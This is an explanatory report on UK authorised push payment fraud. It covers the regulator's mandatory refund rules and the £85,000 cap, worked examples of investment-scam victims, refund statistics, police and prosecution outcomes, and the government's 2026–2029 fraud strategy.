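### Who refunds the victim

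The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud since 7 October 2024. The UK was still the only country with such a requirement in June 2026, Phoebe Seers reported for Reuters.

The victim claims from the bank that sent the payment. As Linklaters' *The PSR's final decision on fighting APP scams has landed* explains, the receiving bank must then reimburse the sending bank for half of the refund. This gives the receiving bank a reason to keep money mules from using its accounts, even though the victim isn't its customer.

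The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and small charities. They apply only to payments between UK accounts made by Faster Payments or CHAPS, a system people often use to buy houses. Victims must claim within 13 months of their last payment to the fraudster. The bank normally has five business days to decide, but can take up to 35 if it needs more information.

A bank can deduct an excess of up to £100 from a fraud victim's refund, unless the customer is vulnerable, according to Banking Exchange's *UK mandates banks to reimburse bank transfer fraud victims*. In a case described in the government's fraud strategy, a woman paid £10,000 to a fake landlord and her bank refunded all but £100.

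The bank can refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Frontier Economics' *APP fraud evaluation final summary report* (2026) describes the standard customers have to meet: take account of relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report where required. Gross negligence is a much higher bar than carelessness, so believing a convincing deepfake shouldn't be enough to lose a refund. Banks can't refuse a claim for gross negligence if the customer's vulnerability left them unable to protect themselves from the scam.

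#### The £85,000 cap

Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, though they can choose to. Someone who loses £150,000 could therefore be left £65,000 short even if every payment qualifies.

The PSR had planned a cap of £415,000 and proposed lowering it to £85,000 about a month before the rules began. Which? called this a U-turn that would reward firms with poor fraud controls. The regulator replied that the lower cap would still cover more than 99% of claims. Both have a point, because very few people lose more than £85,000, but those who do can lose most of their savings, and investment fraud is one of the likelier ways to lose that much.

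The PSR capped reimbursement at £85,000 to match the limit for protected bank deposits at the time. Its *APP scams maximum level of reimbursement policy statement* (2024) also said that the cap wouldn't automatically follow that limit. The deposit limit has since risen to £120,000, while the cap is still £85,000.

#### A victim who gets nearly everything back

The woman in the example at the start of this report sent £250, then £5,000, then £20,000. Suppose the "release fee" was another £1,500 and she made all four transfers through Faster Payments to strangers' accounts at UK banks. She would have lost £26,750.

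She reports the fraud two weeks after the last payment. Her bank finds no gross negligence, deducts the £100 excess and refunds £26,650. It then recovers half of that, £13,325, from the receiving banks. If she counts as vulnerable, she gets the full £26,750. Her refund doesn't depend on whether anyone catches the fraudster.

#### A victim who gets very little back

Now take a man who loses £80,000 to a similar scam, but by three different routes:

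| Payment | Amount | Refund under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Faster Payment to a stranger's UK account | £5,000 | £4,900 |
| Transfer to a bank account overseas | £25,000 | Nothing |
| Transfer to his own account at a crypto exchange, then cryptocurrency to the fraudster | £50,000 | Nothing |
| Total | £80,000 | £4,900 |

He gets back 6% of his money. The £50,000 falls outside the rules because the bank transfer went to an account he controlled, and the payment that reached the fraudster was in cryptocurrency. If he had sent the £50,000 by Faster Payments to a crypto dealer's UK account that he didn't control, he might have had a claim. Victims are unlikely to know this when they pay.

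The man can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service that his bank should have spotted the fraud. The service might award him some of the money, but he would have to argue about what the bank should have noticed, while the woman only had to show that her claim qualified.

From October 2027, crypto firms that serve UK customers will need FCA authorisation. This should bring more of the exchanges that victims use under the FCA's rules, but it won't by itself extend the refund rules to cryptocurrency.

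### How much investment victims get back

Banks returned £106.5 million of the £221.5 million that their customers lost to investment scams in 2025, or 48%. This is the latest rate for investment scams alone. The table compares it with two other types of authorised fraud, using UK Finance's figures for losses and refunds:

| Share of losses returned | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase scams | 65% | 61% | 78% |
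| Romance scams | 63% | 62% | 67% |
| Investment scams | 55% | 46% | 48% |

In the first full year of mandatory refunds, the refund rate for purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, rose by about 16 percentage points. The rate for investment scams rose by only two and was still lower than in 2023.

The low refund rate may be partly temporary. UK Finance counts a case when the bank confirms the fraud, and many of the investment cases in the 2025 figures probably began before October 2024, when refunds were mostly voluntary. The rate could rise as these older cases drop out of the figures. But overseas payments, very large losses and late discoveries will keep it down, and UK Finance doesn't show how much each matters.

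Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that banks returned 65% of all authorised fraud losses in the first half of 2026, up from 62% a year earlier. Investment scams cost customers £126.3 million in those six months, more than half the total for all of 2025, but UK Finance's published summary doesn't give a separate refund rate for them.

The refund rate would probably be much lower if it covered all the losses that investment scam victims report to the police. The £106.5 million that banks returned equals 12% of the £879.8 million in police figures for 2025. This comparison is rough because the two totals cover different groups of cases and some victims may have recovered money in other ways.

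#### Why the regulator's figure is 88%

Politicians and banks most often quote a much higher refund rate. Between October 2024 and March 2026, victims got back 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified under the rules, a total of £316 million (PSR, 2026). Banks settled 82% of claims within five business days.

The 88% figure leaves out claims that didn't qualify, which were 31% of the 438,300 made. In the man's case above, the regulator's data would show a £5,000 loss and a 98% refund, but not the other £75,000. The figure is a good measure of whether banks follow the rules, but a poor guide to how much an investment fraud victim should expect to get back.

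Banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. The regulator sees no sign that the prospect of a refund has made people significantly less cautious. The low rejection rate is weak evidence for that view, because people can become a little more careless without being grossly negligent.

#### Has the refund scheme reduced fraud?

An independent review by the consultancy Frontier Economics found that the reimbursement scheme had cut losses by £73 million a year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026). But UK Finance recorded a 19% rise in losses to authorised fraud in 2025.

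The difference arises partly because Frontier Economics counted scams by when the victim paid, and UK Finance by when the bank closed the case. A victim who paid in early 2025 and realised only in 2026 would be missing from Frontier's data, which it collected in December 2025. Frontier's *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* acknowledges that it therefore can't draw conclusions about long-running scams since the rules began. The scheme may well have reduced quick frauds such as fake online sales, but the review doesn't show that it reduced investment fraud.

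The PSR planned to consult on changes in December 2026. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) lists several issues that matter to victims of investment scams, including the 13-month limit and transfers between a person's own accounts. It also lists how to treat "returns from investment", presumably the small withdrawals that some fraudsters allow to win a victim's trust. The regulator expects to announce its decisions in May 2027 and bring in any changes within six months.

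### What Report Fraud does with a report

Victims claim refunds from their bank and report the crime to Report Fraud. They should ring the bank first, because only a bank can freeze the money within minutes.

The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) describes how the service handles a report. The system sorts reports by type of crime and gives priority to vulnerable people. Each victim gets advice on avoiding another fraud. Analysts look for details they can act on quickly, such as a website to take down, a phone number to block or a bank account to flag. They then decide whether to send the case to a police force, which decides for itself whether to investigate.

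Between January and June 2026, Report Fraud cut its average time for handling a report from 37 days to five. That time covers reviewing and assessing the report, deciding whether to send it to a police force and updating the victim. Many reviews were completed within 24 to 48 hours. Five days is still far too slow to catch money while it is in a mule account, but it could help police take down a fake trading site before many more people fall victim to it.

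More than 180,000 victims received an outcome to their report in the same six months. An "outcome" may be a letter that explains why the police have closed the case and offers some advice. That is better than hearing nothing, a common complaint about Action Fraud. But the police haven't published how many of these cases went to a force, led to an arrest or got anybody's money back.

### Prosecutions and recovered money

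The courts deal with only a small share of fraud. They sentenced 3,631 people for fraud of all kinds in the year to September 2025. The crime survey estimated 4.15 million frauds against individuals in England and Wales over the same period, or about 1,100 for every person sentenced. This ratio isn't the chance of getting caught, because one offender can defraud hundreds of people and many of those sentenced had committed their crimes years earlier.

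The number of fraud prosecutions has fallen by 56% since 2015. About 82% of prosecutions end in a conviction, so the main difficulty seems to be getting cases to court. Fraud cases take more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for the average crime. Investigators have to go through huge amounts of digital evidence, and over two-thirds of cases have a link abroad. There are no separate figures for prosecutions of AI-linked investment fraud.

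Police make many arrests during coordinated campaigns. Operation Henhouse, which involved every UK police force in February 2026, led to 557 arrests, 29% more than the year before. Police seized cash and assets worth £18.1 million and obtained freezing orders over another £9 million.

Those sums came from fraud of every kind, and the National Crime Agency gives no figure for how much victims got back. Even if all £27.1 million had come from investment fraud and gone to its victims, it would have covered only 3% of the losses they reported in 2025. Most victims have a far better chance of getting money back through a bank refund than through the police.

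The agency also counts "disruptions", a term that covers anything with evidence of an effect on serious crime, such as an arrest, a website takedown or a successful education campaign. Fraud disruptions across all law enforcement rose to 5,500 in 2025/26, and police rated 616 of them as having a major or moderate impact.

Police abroad do some of the most relevant work. In January 2026, Nigerian police raided a scam centre after intelligence from Meta led to its address. They arrested seven men who, according to the National Crime Agency, are accused of posing as cryptocurrency traders on social media to target people in Britain and the United States. Raids like this can stop a fraud at its source, but they depend on platforms sharing intelligence and foreign police being willing to act.

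### The government's fraud strategy

The government published its three-year strategy in March 2026, with more than £250 million in funding. That is about £83 million a year, while fraud in England and Wales costs an estimated £14.4 billion a year.

#### AI

The Home Office plans to try out an AI tool that checks websites for signs of fraud and helps investigators request the sites' removal. It is also working with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, on a framework for testing software that detects deepfakes. Other planned tools would help police trace criminal assets and sort through evidence.

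These are mostly ways for the authorities to use AI. The strategy's only commitment on the models that fraudsters use is to keep working with technology companies to make those models more secure. The website tool could help against investment fraud whether or not the advert was a deepfake, because nearly all investment scammers need somewhere to show victims a false balance.

#### Industry

The largest project is the £31 million Online Crime Centre, where police, intelligence agencies, banks, phone companies and technology firms are meant to share data. At the moment, a platform may know who bought an advert, a phone company may know who rang the victim, and a bank may know where the money went, but nobody sees the whole fraud. Sharing these details quickly could let a bank stop the next victim's payment.

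A smaller project gives some idea of what this might achieve. Since July 2025, the NECC and eight large banks have combined some of their data on suspected money laundering. They have sent more than 100 pieces of intelligence to law enforcement and more than 50 to banks. The NECC hasn't published how many frauds this prevented.

The strategy also includes a promise to have a system in place by early 2028 for tracing scam calls and texts to their source, and a threat to legislate on advertising if the industry's voluntary work isn't enough.

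#### Policing

Responsibility for policing fraud will move to a planned National Police Service, which will include the National Crime Agency. It isn't yet clear whether the City of London Police will continue to run Report Fraud. The government also wants judge-only trials for the most complex fraud cases, and a charter in 2027 setting out the minimum service victims should receive.

A reorganisation could reduce the confusion over who investigates what, but it could also distract specialist teams for several years. The Home Office says it will keep improving the existing system in the meantime.

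#### Progress and criticism

Progress since March has been mixed. Report Fraud is faster, and Ofcom has published its draft advertising code. The Online Crime Centre was due to begin work in April, but the NECC doesn't expect it to be fully operational until 2027–28. In the most recent government step, on 1 December, ministers said they supported Ofcom's proposals, but their statement gave the police and banks no new powers.

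The banks are the strategy's most persistent critics. Their trade body, UK Finance, calls it an important step but says voluntary measures have produced inconsistent results. It says technology and phone companies should have enforceable duties and help pay for fraud prevention. In July, Ruth Ray, its managing director of economic crime, said reimbursing victims "is not stopping fraud".

Banks would save money if other companies shared the cost, so their argument is partly self-interested, but their own data give it some support. In the first half of 2026, 58% of authorised fraud cases started on online platforms and another 16% on phone networks. Each accounted for a third of the losses. These figures rely on what victims told their banks, and some victims won't know how the fraudster found them.

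But banks also open the accounts that receive the stolen money. Making platforms pay a share wouldn't help the man who lost £50,000 in cryptocurrency unless the government also extended the refund rules to payments like his.
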